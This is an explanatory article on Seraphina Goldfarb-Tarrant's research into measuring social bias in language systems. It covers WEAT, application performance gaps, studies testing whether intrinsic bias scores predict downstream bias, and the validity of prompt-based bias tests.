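# Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant's research on measuring social bias in language systems

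## Bias metrics, harms and the research question

Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant is a researcher in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds computer systems to handle human language. She took her doctorate at the University of Edinburgh and in 2023 joined Cohere, a company that develops large language models. She was its Head of Safety in October 2026, when she was on the programme of the Stanford Center for AI Safety's *SAFE Annual Meeting 2026*. She writes in *About me* that her job at Cohere covers "both the practice and the theory" of evaluating and reducing harms from such models.

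Throughout her papers on social bias, Goldfarb-Tarrant asks whether a language system's bias score reliably predicts how the system will treat people. She first took up this question with Marchant and colleagues in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), which compared bias metrics and appeared at a conference in 2021. Understanding the question requires knowing how language systems represent words, what harms they can do, and how researchers turn either of these into a score.

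### Word embeddings and downstream tasks

A computer model can only process words as numbers. A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word as a point in space, with words used in similar ways close together. An algorithm processes a large body of text and adjusts each word's numbers according to the words around it, so "nurse" ends up near "hospital". If "she" appears around "nurse" more often than "he" does, "nurse" also ends up nearer to "she" than to "he".

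GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings, came out in 2014. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) used a version that gives 300 numbers to each of 2.2 million different words, computed from about 840 billion words of web text.

Few developers repeat that work for every product. Most start from a model or a set of embeddings already trained on general text, a stage known as pre-training, and then train a further model for a specific job, called the downstream task. Examples include hate speech detection and coreference resolution, which means working out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", "she" refers to the farmer, but a system that relies on stereotypes may link it to the nurse.

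Embeddings drew so much attention from bias researchers because many applications share the same pre-trained starting point, and a bias in it could in principle reach all of them. GloVe and its 2013 predecessor, word2vec, give each word one fixed list of numbers regardless of the sentence. Large language models compute a new list for each word from its context, but their developers still pre-train them on general text and then adapt them to particular uses.

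### Allocational and representational harm

Researchers usually divide the harms of language systems into allocational and representational harms. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) describes allocational harm as the unfair distribution of resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, among social groups. A résumé filter that rejects qualified women causes this kind of harm. Representational harm arises when a system portrays a group less favourably than others, demeans it, or fails to recognise that it exists. For example, a search engine causes representational harm if it returns demeaning pages for a query about an ethnic group, even if nobody loses a job or a loan as a result.

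Researchers disagree about how to classify the harm when a system works worse for some people, such as a speech recogniser that makes more errors on African-American dialects. Goldfarb-Tarrant and her co-authors classify such differences in performance as allocational harm, while Blodgett and colleagues classify them as representational. A more recent overview by Talat and Blodgett (2025), in *Ethics and Bias in Natural Language Processing*, puts them in a separate category, quality-of-service harm. As a result, two papers can report the same measurement and claim to have studied different harms.

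### Measuring inside the model: WEAT

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues divide bias metrics by where they measure bias. Intrinsic metrics measure it in a model's internal representations and can be computed without running an application. Extrinsic metrics measure it in how an application treats or serves different groups.

The most common intrinsic metric for embeddings is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). It compares how close two sets of target words, X and Y (career words and family words, for instance), are to each of two sets of attribute words, A and B (male words and female words). WEAT measures closeness by cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers drawn as arrows. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

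For each target word *w*, the researcher takes its mean similarity to the words in A and subtracts its mean similarity to the words in B:

$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(\vec{w},\vec{a})-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(\vec{w},\vec{b})$$

The effect size, which is the figure papers usually report, is the difference between the average scores of the two target sets, divided by the standard deviation of the scores of all the target words together:

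$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}$$

In an invented example, "salary" scores +0.20, "office" +0.10, "home" −0.05 and "wedding" −0.15. A positive score means the word is closer to the male words. The career words average +0.15 and the family words −0.10, a difference of 0.25. Dividing this by the population standard deviation of the four scores, about 0.135, gives an effect size of about 1.9, where the maximum is 2.0.

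Because the difference is divided by the standard deviation, the effect size reflects how cleanly the two sets of words separate. It would still be 1.9 if all four scores were a tenth as large, so even a tiny difference can produce an effect size near the maximum when the separation is clean.

WEAT is also known to be sensitive to the choice of word lists and to how often the words occur in the training text. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) advises caution with WEAT results because Ethayarajh and colleagues proved in 2019 that the test systematically overestimates bias.

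### Measuring in the application: performance gaps

Extrinsic metrics need a working application and test data labelled with the group each example concerns. Most are performance gaps (differences between groups in how well the system does), and two of these are standard.

Recall is the share of the people who should be selected that the system actually selects. The recall gap is recall for the privileged group minus recall for the other group, and a system with no recall gap satisfies equality of opportunity. Precision is the share of the people selected who should have been. The precision gap is calculated the same way, and a system with no precision gap satisfies predictive parity. For both measures, a positive number means the system works better for the privileged group.

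Take an invented hiring filter that handles applications from 100 qualified men and 100 qualified women, along with many unqualified applicants of both sexes.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants selected | 80 | 60 |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 20 | 15 |
| Recall | 80/100 = 0.80 | 60/100 = 0.60 |
| Precision | 80/100 = 0.80 | 60/75 = 0.80 |

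The recall gap is 0.20 because the filter rejects 40 qualified women but only 20 qualified men. The precision gap is zero because four in five selected candidates are qualified in both groups, so an auditor who computed only precision would judge the filter fair.

Which gap matters more depends on the task. In coreference resolution, Goldfarb-Tarrant and her co-authors consider missed links more harmful than false ones, for example when a system fails to connect "she" with a farmer or a chief executive. In hate speech detection, both kinds of error do harm. Missed cases leave abuse of minorities online, and false alarms censor harmless posts, which earlier studies had found happens disproportionately to posts in African-American English.

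### From evidence about text to a score for debiasing

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) introduced WEAT in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* to show that ordinary text carries human-like associations and that a purely statistical program picks them up. It was not originally a way to grade models. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test from psychology, in which people sort words into paired categories as fast as they can. People are quicker when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when insects do, and psychologists take the difference in speed as a sign of association. WEAT uses the closeness between word embeddings instead of speed.

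In the 2016 draft, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues report finding every association they looked for. The effect size for flowers and insects was 1.50, while the original experiment with 32 people found 1.35. For male and female names with career and family words, it was 1.81, while the psychological test found 0.72 among 38,797 people who took it online. The researchers say the human and WEAT effect sizes can't be compared, because the human experiments measure variation among people and WEAT measures variation among words. The 1.81 therefore does not mean that the embeddings were more than twice as biased as the people who took the test.

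The draft also reports a related test, which compared how strongly the embeddings associated each of 50 occupation words with women against the percentage of women in that occupation in the United States. The correlation was 0.90, so some of what such tests pick up is an accurate record of who does which job. This suited the original purpose, which was to find out what text contains, but it makes a high score harder to interpret as an amount of harm.

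Many researchers still came to read it that way. Those working on debiasing, which means changing training data or a model to reduce measured bias, needed a number they could lower. WEAT was easy to compute and already known. A team could measure an embedding, alter it, measure again and report the drop as progress. *The Geometry of Distributed Representations for Better Alignment, Attenuated Bias* (2020), a dissertation on reducing bias in embeddings, treats a WEAT value closer to zero as less bias. Other researchers translated the test into six more languages and adapted it to whole sentences and to models that take context into account. Goldfarb-Tarrant and her co-authors counted 34 papers that had used WEAT or its sentence version since January 2020 at the main conferences on computational linguistics and on fairness. They call the change of purpose "a somewhat muddy logical journey".

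Debiasing an embedding helps people only if the applications that use it treat them more fairly as a result. Goldfarb-Tarrant and her co-authors knew of no earlier research confirming that this happens. If it did not, researchers risked making misleading claims about fair systems, spending their effort on the wrong problem, and creating a false sense of security.

The assumption had some basis, because Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had sketched how the link might work. They described a crude program that judges the mood of a text by adding up how close each word lies to pleasant and unpleasant words. Since European-American names lie closer to the pleasant words than African-American names do, swapping one name for another would change the result for an otherwise identical sentence. But the researchers called this program a straw man. Most real applications put a further trained model between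 the embeddings and the output, and that model can discard an association, amplify it or learn a new one from its own training data. Researchers outside the study of bias had also already found that scores for how well embeddings capture the meaning of words poorly predicted performance in applications.

### Unstated assumptions

The gap between embedding and application was part of a wider problem. Blodgett and colleagues surveyed 146 papers on bias in NLP, 54 of them about embeddings, and complained that the literature was "rife with unstated assumptions" about which system behaviours are harmful, in what ways, to whom and why. Sixteen per cent of the papers gave a vague motivation or none, and 32 per cent had no apparent ethical motivation and often focused on system performance instead.

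The surveyed papers also used "racial bias" for different problems. Some examined names that lie close to unpleasant words in an embedding, some examined mood classifiers whose scores change with the name in a sentence, and others examined toxicity detectors that rate African-American English as more offensive. The first two problems concern people mentioned in a text, while the third disadvantages the people who write it.

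Thirty of the surveyed papers, about 21 per cent, gave allocational harm as a reason for the work, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Some authors justified studying stereotypes by their supposed effect on résumé filtering, without measuring that effect. This was especially common in papers on embeddings.

Blodgett and colleagues want researchers to treat representational harms as harmful in their own right and to state plainly why a given behaviour is wrong. They do not ask everyone to measure hiring outcomes. This might seem to justify WEAT, since a stereotyped association would matter whether or not it keeps anyone from getting a job. The justification is weak for a product, because nobody is portrayed in a stereotyped way until an application shows the embedding's associations to a reader. It is stronger for the study of texts, where Goldfarb-Tarrant and her co-authors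 accept WEAT as a description of what people have written.

In her doctoral thesis, *Fairness in transfer learning for natural language processing*, Goldfarb-Tarrant (2024) asks why NLP systems have improved so little despite all the research on their biases. She blames two faults in the field. The first is poorly tested metrics. The field has no standard methods of measurement, many studies use their own one-off methods, and small differences between these methods produce contradictory results that nobody can reconcile. An untested metric can also create an illusion of progress.

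The other fault is that many studies test only one stage of a system. A language system has several components and goes through several rounds of training, and fairness can change at each of them. If a team removes an association from the embeddings, it could come back when the classifier trains on skewed labels, and a test of the embeddings alone would miss it.

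## Whether bias inside a model predicts bias in an application

To find out whether WEAT scores predict unfair treatment, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues needed many versions of the same embedding with different amounts of bias. If the scores do predict it, applications built on the more biased versions should show larger performance gaps. Earlier work had concentrated on reducing bias in embeddings, but the 2021 study also increased it, which gave the researchers a wider range of scores to compare.

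### Making embeddings more and less biased

The researchers altered the embeddings in two ways. The first, data balancing, changes the text before training. To reduce bias, they removed some stereotyped sentences, such as "She was a talented housekeeper". To increase it, they removed sentences that go against the stereotype, such as "He was a talented housekeeper". They always removed less than 5 per cent of the text.

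Attract-Repel is an algorithm that adjusts a finished embedding by pulling chosen pairs of words together and pushing others apart. To reduce bias, the researchers used it to move "she" towards "analyst" and away from "housekeeper", and to increase bias they did the reverse. A large company that trains its own embeddings could use data balancing, while a small company that downloads them would need something like Attract-Repel.

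They avoided popular debiasing methods that subtract a "gender direction" from an embedding. Gonen and Goldberg had found in 2019 that words keep much the same neighbours after this subtraction, so these methods could lower WEAT scores without changing much else.

For each version of an embedding, the researchers computed WEAT, trained an application on top of it and measured the precision and recall gaps. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between WEAT and each gap. The correlation is 1 if the two rise together in a straight line, −1 if one falls in a straight line as the other rises, and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

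They did this with two kinds of embedding, word2vec and fastText. Unlike word2vec, fastText builds a word's embedding partly from fragments of the word, so the embeddings of "childish" and "child" have some fragments in common.

One application was English coreference resolution, which the researchers tested on WinoBias, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence fits a stereotype about jobs and the other swaps the pronoun. The gap is the difference in performance between the two kinds of sentence. They left out Spanish coreference because grammatical gender reveals the answer. The other application was hate speech detection in English and Spanish. For English, the researchers labelled 10,000 tweets by hand as targeting men, women or neither.

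Spanish also needed new word lists. The existing Spanish WEAT was a literal translation from English. It kept the name "Amy", which is uncommon in Spanish and sounds upper-class, and it turned "firearms" into *arma de fuego*, a three-word phrase with no entry in a word embedding. More seriously, nearly all its nouns for science and art were grammatically feminine, such as *ciencia* (science) and *novela* (novel). Words of the same grammatical gender lie closer together in an embedding, so the test partly measured grammar. The researchers replaced many of these nouns with words that have masculine and feminine forms, such as *científico* and *científica*.

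No WEAT list existed for bias against migrants, so Goldfarb-Tarrant and her colleagues wrote one to test how names like Joaquín and Brayan are associated with pleasant and unpleasant words. They took the names from a study in which people ranked names by social class, reasoning that class is closely correlated with being a migrant. Scores may therefore reflect attitudes to class as much as to migration.

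### Results by task

The relationship was clearest in coreference with word2vec, where WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with both gaps. With fastText there was no significant correlation. The researchers had expected coreference to show the clearest relationship, because WinoBias and WEAT both use career words, and moving "she" closer to a job directly helps a system link the two. They suspect that fastText is less predictable because changing one word also affects others that share its fragments.

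In English hate speech detection, the combined results from the two modification methods showed no relationship. When the researchers separated the methods, WEAT and the recall gap tended to rise and fall together with Attract-Repel, but tended to move in opposite directions with data balancing. A drop in WEAT alone was therefore not enough to tell whether the recall gap had grown or shrunk. Precision had no correlation with WEAT under either method.

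The choice of embedding mattered even before any modification. With fastText, the detector's precision was 10 points higher for hate speech against men than for hate speech against women. With word2vec it was 4 points lower.

The Spanish results did not support WEAT either. For gender, the only correlation was moderate and negative, for precision with fastText. For migrants, a positive correlation appeared only for recall with fastText and data balancing, and the researchers thought it was probably noise because they had few data points.

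Goldfarb-Tarrant and her co-authors write in their title that intrinsic metrics "do not correlate" with application bias, but in the abstract they report only "no reliable correlation" across all tasks and languages. The abstract is closer to the evidence, since they did find a correlation for coreference with word2vec. They give scatterplots and descriptions but no coefficients, so readers cannot tell exactly how strong a "moderate" correlation was. Even the weaker conclusion is a problem for anyone who reports a lower WEAT score as progress, because whether the score predicts application bias depends on the task, the embedding and the debiasing method.

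### The objection that the tests measured different biases

*Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (Katô and Miyao, 2024) argued that the 2021 comparison was often unfair because WEAT and the application tests measured different biases. For example, one of WEAT's word lists tests whether an embedding associates mathematics with men and the arts with women, while WinoBias tests whether a system associates doctors with men and secretaries with women. An embedding could have one of these gender biases without the other.

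They repeated the English experiments with word lists taken from the application tests. For WinoBias, they used its stereotypically male and female jobs along with "he", "him", "she" and "her". For hate speech, they picked words typical of hateful tweets and of tweets about each group. They added a comparison between white-sounding and African-American-sounding tweets. By varying the settings of data balancing and Attract-Repel, they produced 45 embeddings, more than twice as many data points as in the 2021 study. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings and does not require the relationship to be linear.

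| Application test | WEAT's correlation with the gaps, matched lists | Same, original WEAT lists |
|---|---|---|
| WinoBias (gender) | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Hate speech (gender) | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Hate speech (race) | −0.23 to 0.24 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

The change for coreference is large, and it held for both word2vec and fastText. But Katô and Miyao used the new lists both to measure bias and, in expanded form, to choose which words to move when they altered the embeddings. In the matched runs, they moved the jobs that WinoBias tests. In the others, they mainly moved words about careers, family, science and art, which may have left the WinoBias jobs largely where they were. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from better measurement. With the original lists, they also did not find the moderate word2vec correlation that the 2021 study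 had reported.

Matching made little difference for hate speech. Katô and Miyao suggest that WinoBias resembles WEAT because both test which of two jobs goes with a gendered word, whereas a hateful word does not by itself make a tweet hate speech. Their analysis also shows why a single score is a poor guide here. If an embedding places African-American-sounding words near hateful ones, a detector should flag more tweets containing the former. It would catch more real hate speech but also raise more false alarms, so recall for that group would rise and precision would fall. The correlations for precision and recall had the expected signs but were small.

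Even for coreference, they advise against replacing WinoBias with WEAT. When an embedding's WEAT score was zero, the coreference system still had a gap of about 0.1 in its F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Highly correlated measures rise and fall together but need not reach zero together, so a developer who stopped debiasing when WEAT reached zero would underestimate the remaining bias. Matching the lists also requires already having the application's test data, which makes WEAT less convenient.

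Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in language models. In *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, they compared 19 models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2, and found few significant positive correlations between intrinsic and extrinsic metrics. One of their intrinsic metrics was CEAT, a version of WEAT that combines results from many sentences. To match it more closely to a measure of toxicity in generated text, they replaced its pleasant and unpleasant words with toxic and non-toxic ones. Its correlation with gender differences in toxicity rose from 0.21 to 0.91, but the correlation for race stayed at 0.41.

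### Debiasing the application and looking inside

The 2021 study altered the embedding and observed the effect on the application. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) did the reverse in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*. They debiased a language model while training it for an application, then checked how its internal representations had changed.

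Most of their experiments used RoBERTa, a language model with about 120 million parameters (adjustable numbers). In one task, the system predicted a person's occupation from a biography on the web. RoBERTa turned the biography into a list of numbers, and a small classification layer used those numbers to predict the occupation. The researchers debiased the system by changing its training biographies with three methods. Scrubbing deletes first names and words such as "she" and "husband". Subsampling discards biographies until each occupation has as many women as men, and oversampling repeats some biographies to reach the same balance.

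They then measured gender extractability, or how easily a small classifier, called a probe, can recover gender from the model's representations. The probe trains on growing portions of the data, and a good representation lets it predict gender after seeing only a few examples. The researchers express this as a compression rate:

$$\text{compression}=\frac{\text{bits needed to record everyone's gender without the model}}{\text{bits needed with the probe's predictions}}$$

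For 1,000 people and two genders, the top number is 1,000 bits. If the probe's predictions reduce the total to 250 bits, the compression rate is 4. A rate of 1 means the predictions don't reduce the total.

To measure bias in the application, they calculated the recall gap between women and men in each occupation and correlated it with the percentage of women in that occupation. A correlation near 1 means that the system recognises women better, relative to men, in occupations with a larger share of women. The correlation measures how closely the errors follow the stereotype, but not how large they are.

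Finally, the researchers froze RoBERTa and trained a new classification layer on the original, unbalanced biographies. If debiasing had removed gender from RoBERTa's representations, the bias should not have returned.

| Training data | Compression rate | Recall-gap correlation | After retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
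| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Subsampling was by far the best method when judged by the application alone. It cut the correlation from 0.76 to 0.32, but retraining one layer raised it to 0.70. Subsampling had barely changed the compression rate, a sign that RoBERTa still held the information. Orgad and colleagues call this superficial debiasing. Scrubbing reduced the correlation much less at first, but the reduction lasted through retraining.

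In a further experiment, the researchers left the original RoBERTa unchanged and trained only a classification layer on subsampled data. The correlation was 0.16, compared with 0.84 for a layer trained on the original data. A developer who releases such a model as "debiased" could mislead others who reuse it, because they will normally replace that layer with one trained for their own task.

In the second task, coreference resolution, the compression rate explained 82 per cent of the variance in the F1 gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, while CEAT explained 25 per cent. After retraining, the compression rate explained 71 per cent and CEAT less than 1 per cent.

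The probe did much worse on occupations. It explained 5 per cent of the variance in the recall-gap correlation before retraining and 30 per cent afterwards. With DeBERTa, another language model, it explained 2 per cent before and 12 per cent afterwards. Some increase after retraining makes sense, since the balanced classification layers had been hiding bias that the probe could still detect. But a developer would have learned little from the probe about how the finished system would behave before any retraining.

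### How far to trust the probe

Later the same year, two of the three researchers, Orgad and Belinkov (2022), found in *Choose Your Lenses* that the probe's success depended heavily on the text they used. The strongest earlier result for occupation prediction came from the retrained systems, where the compression rate correlated with a measure of whether a predicted occupation is equally trustworthy for men and women (r² = 0.567). That experiment used the same biographies for the probe and the application. When they ran the probe on WinoBias sentences instead, r² fell to 0.025, and the correlations with the other bias measures for this task disappeared too.

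Katô and Miyao's results with matched word lists suggest the same. An intrinsic metric is more likely to predict an application's behaviour when it uses that application's data, so Orgad and Belinkov recommend choosing closely related data. This limits the probe's value as a general bias score for a pre-trained model whose future uses are unknown. It can still complement an application test by revealing superficial debiasing that the test misses.

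In *MultiContrievers*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) studied dense retrievers, which are search systems that turn a question and a collection of documents into lists of numbers and return the documents that best match the question. They trained 25 retrievers from 25 versions of BERT that differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training data. Gender was 9 to 47 per cent easier to extract from the retrievers than from the original BERT models.

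The retrievers also performed differently on questions about women, such as "Who was the first female prime minister of Finland?", than on questions about men. To test whether the gender information caused this gap, the researchers used iterative nullspace projection, which trains a classifier to detect gender and then removes the part of the representation that the classifier relies on. The compression rate fell to 1.4, close to the minimum of 1.

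Performance on questions that mention gender dropped by about 5 points, while performance on neutral questions about people stayed the same, so the retrievers had been using gender information. But performance dropped equally for questions about women and men, so the gap between them remained. The researchers concluded that the bias came from the documents, the questions or both. For example, the articles about women might be less informative, or the questions about them might be harder. The researchers tested only one type of retriever, in English. Their method also removes only information that a linear classifier can find, so some gender information may have remained.

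Goldfarb-Tarrant's thesis summary describes probing as "both predictive of downstream bias and robust to different modelling choices", and also reports the retrieval finding. The coreference results support this claim about probing well, but it is too broad for the evidence as a whole. For occupations, the probe predicted little until the researchers retrained the last layer, and the relationship disappeared on different text. In the retrieval study, removing gender information made the retrievers worse for everyone and no fairer, which shows that this information may not cause unequal performance even when a system uses it.

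### Evidence from large language models

People now often use large language models by giving them written instructions, without training a new classification layer. Researchers have therefore recently compared what a model associates with a group with the decisions it makes about members of that group.

Abdullah X (August 2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested whether a model's associations predict its decisions, using Chilean surnames and eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini. To measure association, the study had each model divide 100 points among levels of university prestige, or among types of secondary school, for a given surname. To measure decisions, it had the models score invented candidates for academic places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid, changing only the candidates' names.

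Seven of the eight models gave significantly more high-status points to elite surnames than to common ones. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the largest difference, 62 points, yet its decision scores for the two groups differed by 0.01 points. In five models, the effect on decisions was small enough to meet a preset limit of a tenth of a standard deviation. Llama 4 Maverick had one of the weakest associations, at 7 points, but the largest standardised effect in favour of elite names, just under that limit. Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision effect was 0.20 (p = 0.63).

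That correlation is weak evidence on its own. With eight models, a standard calculation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.6 to 0.8. Most of the decision effects were also close to zero, which left little for the associations to predict. Abdullah X had planned repeat runs and a test in English but cancelled them when spending reached $7.10, above the preset ceiling of $6.75. The study also measured associations from the models' answers, so it did not test an intrinsic metric in the strict sense. Its better-supported finding is that a model's strong stereotype about a name can have little effect on its decisions when it has other evidence.

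*Can AI Judge You?* (November 2026), a study of hiring systems, found a similar split. Models could favour one gender or leave out names associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes when asked to invent example candidates, but they showed little or no bias on average when scoring résumés against a clear job description. Some differences were still large. For the same orthopaedic surgeon's résumé, one model gave a median score of 78 with Hispanic male names and 85 with South Asian female names.

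Other research has found closer links. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reviews earlier studies and describes weak or negligible correlations between bias inside a model and bias in an application when developers fine-tune the model (train it further for a task), but stronger ones when they only prompt it. The extra training may explain the difference. The form of the test may also matter. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) cites a 2025 argument that results match a model's decisions better when the test has it compare several options than when it sees one at a time.

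*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) offers a partial explanation for the poor correlations. Simple probes for detecting bias scored a perfect 1.0 on artificial texts that differed only in a demographic term, but between 0.55 and 0.75 on realistic text (0.5 is chance). Researchers usually run intrinsic tests on artificial text, where the signal is strongest, but applications receive realistic text from their users.

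## Whether a bias test measures what it claims to measure

A bias score may fail to predict how an application treats people because the test did not measure the relevant bias. Katô and Miyao made this objection to comparing WEAT with WinoBias. In *This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ungless and colleagues (2023) looked for the same problem in tests that give a language model a sentence to complete or score. Such tests became more common as researchers moved from word embeddings to pre-trained language models.

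### Measurement modelling

The survey relies on measurement modelling, a framework from the social sciences that separates what a researcher wants to measure (the construct) from the procedure for measuring it (its operationalisation). Van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues (2022), in *Undesirable Biases in NLP*, give the example of intelligence. Nobody can observe it directly, so psychologists use an IQ test as an imperfect stand-in. Social bias in a language model is also a construct, and a score from a set of prompts is one way to operationalise it.

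Validity is the degree to which a test measures the concept it is meant to measure. There are several kinds of validity, and a test can do well on one and badly on another.

| Kind of validity | What a valid test does | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Covers the relevant parts of the construct and nothing irrelevant | A test of gender bias includes only men and women |
| Convergent | Agrees with other established measures of the same construct | Two stereotype tests rank the same models in different orders |
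| Predictive | Correctly predicts a related outcome | An embedding's WEAT score falls, but the application's performance gap stays the same |
| Ecological | Gives results that hold in real use | Researchers adjust a model's word probabilities so that common words don't distort the score, and the result no longer reflects how people use the model |
| Consequential | Has acceptable effects when people rely on it | Developers see a low score for a pre-trained model and assume that every product built on it is safe |

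A bias test can be reliable, meaning that repeating it gives the same result, without measuring bias. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues point out that making a test more reliable can make it a worse measure of bias, and vice versa. If researchers let a model continue a prompt freely and check the text for toxicity, they see something close to its normal behaviour, but the score can change with the settings for generating text. Limiting the model to a fixed list of words makes the test easier to repeat, but the test then captures fewer kinds of bias.

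### The pirates example

Ahn and Oh's 2021 test of ethnic bias has a language model fill the gap in "People who came from ____ are pirates". They consider the model biased to the extent that it favours some countries over others, such as Somalia over Austria. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues use this prompt to show how hard it is to say what an unbiased model would answer.

Suppose a model gives Somalia a probability of 1 per cent and Austria 2 per cent in a neutral sentence. When the sentence ends in either "pirates" or "sailors", the probabilities are 6 per cent for Somalia and 1 per cent for Austria.

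| What an unbiased model would do | Verdict on the invented model |
|---|---|
| Keep each country's usual probability when the sentence mentions pirates | Biased, because Somalia rises from 1 to 6 per cent and Austria falls from 2 to 1 |
| Make every country equally likely | Biased, because Somalia is six times as likely as Austria |
| Make countries with similar geography and history equally likely | Undecided, because Austria has no coast and Somalia does |
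| Keep the gap between two countries the same for all words about the sea | Unbiased, because the gap is 5 points for both pirates and sailors |

The first two standards require the model to ignore that Austria is landlocked. The last one allows for geography, but it would also pass a model that links Somalis with piracy as strongly as with sailing. Goldfarb-Tarrant and her co-authors do not choose a standard, since none is obviously right. Until a researcher chooses one, the five-point gap cannot show whether the model is biased. They therefore want researchers to state, for every test, the harm it addresses, the output a good model would give, and how the test detects a departure from that output.

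### What the survey of 90 tests found

To see how often researchers provide this information, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, a large archive of NLP papers, and followed citations from eight influential papers. They found 406 candidates and kept 77 that proposed a bias test using prompts or templates. Some papers contained more than one test, so there were 90 tests in total. For each test, they recorded how its designers described bias and good behaviour, and how those designers chose the prompts, the metric and the words that stand for each group.

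In 22 per cent of the tests, it was unclear how a good model should behave, and in 11 per cent it was unclear which bias the designers were studying. The surveyed tests came after Blodgett and colleagues' well-known 2020 complaint about vague definitions, so the problem persisted despite it.

Sixty-eight per cent of the tests covered only upstream models, which are pre-trained models not yet adapted to a particular use. This threatens predictive validity, because the researchers knew of no study showing a clear link between upstream bias and the behaviour of systems that generate text.

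The choice of words was another weakness. Designers gave no reason for their demographic terms in 71 per cent of the tests and did not list the terms in 20 per cent. One paper borrowed "schoolgirl" from an older study of embeddings, which had paired it with "schoolboy". Without its pair, the word brings in pornographic associations, so a test that uses it to represent women in general may measure something else.

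The tests also covered a narrow range of languages and models. Eighty-seven per cent used only English, and 42 per cent examined a single model, which makes it hard to know whether their results apply to other models. Gender was the most common subject, at 38 per cent, and most of these tests considered only men and women.

These percentages depend on judgement, because two readers may disagree about whether a definition is clear. The researchers assigned a tenth of the Anthology papers to more than one annotator and used the disagreements to refine their categories, but only one person coded each of the rest. Searching only in English may have exaggerated the share of English tests. The researchers also excluded papers that reused an existing test unchanged, so the figures describe the tests researchers proposed, not how often they were used. The survey appeared in May 2023, before most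 of today's chat models. A missing explanation does not prove that a test is invalid, but it prevents other people from checking.

### Sentiment and equal treatment

Twenty-six per cent of the tests measured sentiment, which is how positive or negative a text sounds. They counted a model as biased if its text about marginalised groups was more negative than its other text. But stereotypes can be positive, so a model that keeps describing Asian people as good at maths, or women as caring, would do well on such a test. Sentiment also misses stereotypes about food or dress, which are often neutral.

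An alternative is regard, a measure Sheng and colleagues introduced in 2019 of the attitude a text expresses towards a group. A sentence saying that a group likes partying sounds cheerful but may show low regard for its members. Regard is closer to what a bias test is meant to measure, but it depends on one classifier, which becomes less reliable the more the texts differ from those it was designed for.

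Sentiment tests often also assume that an unbiased model gives every group the same score. A model that wrote equally hateful text about everyone would meet this standard. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues add that the same amount of negative text may do more damage to a group that readers already stereotype, because people tend to remember information that confirms what they already believe.

Equal treatment can also conflict with accuracy. Suppose nine in ten nurses are women and a model writes "she" for nine in ten nurses. A designer who wants the model to match employment figures would call it unbiased, while one who wants no association between gender and jobs would call it biased. Van der Wal and colleagues give the example of a system for detecting heart conditions, which has to take a patient's sex and ethnicity into account. The case for equal treatment is much stronger when a person's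 group should make no difference, as when a hiring system scores two résumés that differ only in the name.

The survey ends with questions for designers to answer when they publish a test:

- What should the model do, how does the test measure departures from that, and how do those departures relate to a harm?
- Why these models, and would the test work on others?
- Why these demographic terms, and in which cultures do they make sense?
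- Does the test allow for other ways in which language expresses identity, such as dialect, and for genders other than male and female?
- Do the prompts resemble real use, and do the results predict how an application will behave?
- Could the test itself cause harm?

### Two related approaches

Van der Wal and colleagues want NLP researchers to borrow more from psychometrics, the branch of psychology concerned with measuring things like intelligence and self-control. They recommend checking reliability by rewording prompts, retraining a model from different random starting values, and seeing whether a test's items agree with one another. They also stress divergent validity, meaning that a test should not correlate strongly with things it isn't supposed to measure. For example, a small model that doesn't understand the prompts may answer at random and so appear less biased than a larger model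 simply because it is less capable.

They are more favourable to intrinsic metrics than Goldfarb-Tarrant is. An application test reveals harm in one setting, but the same model may have many uses. Measuring bias inside the model could help developers find the cause of a harm and predict problems in other uses, though they would still have to test those predictions. They also don't think researchers must first agree on a definition of bias, since psychologists have made progress on intelligence without an agreed definition, but each researcher does need to state their own assumptions.

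The two groups also disagree about what validity covers. Van der Wal and colleagues leave out consequential validity because a test's effect on society does not determine whether it measures bias. Goldfarb-Tarrant and her co-authors consider it a validity problem if a test makes developers overconfident. Their disagreement is partly about terminology, since both groups warn that bad tests can create a false sense of security.

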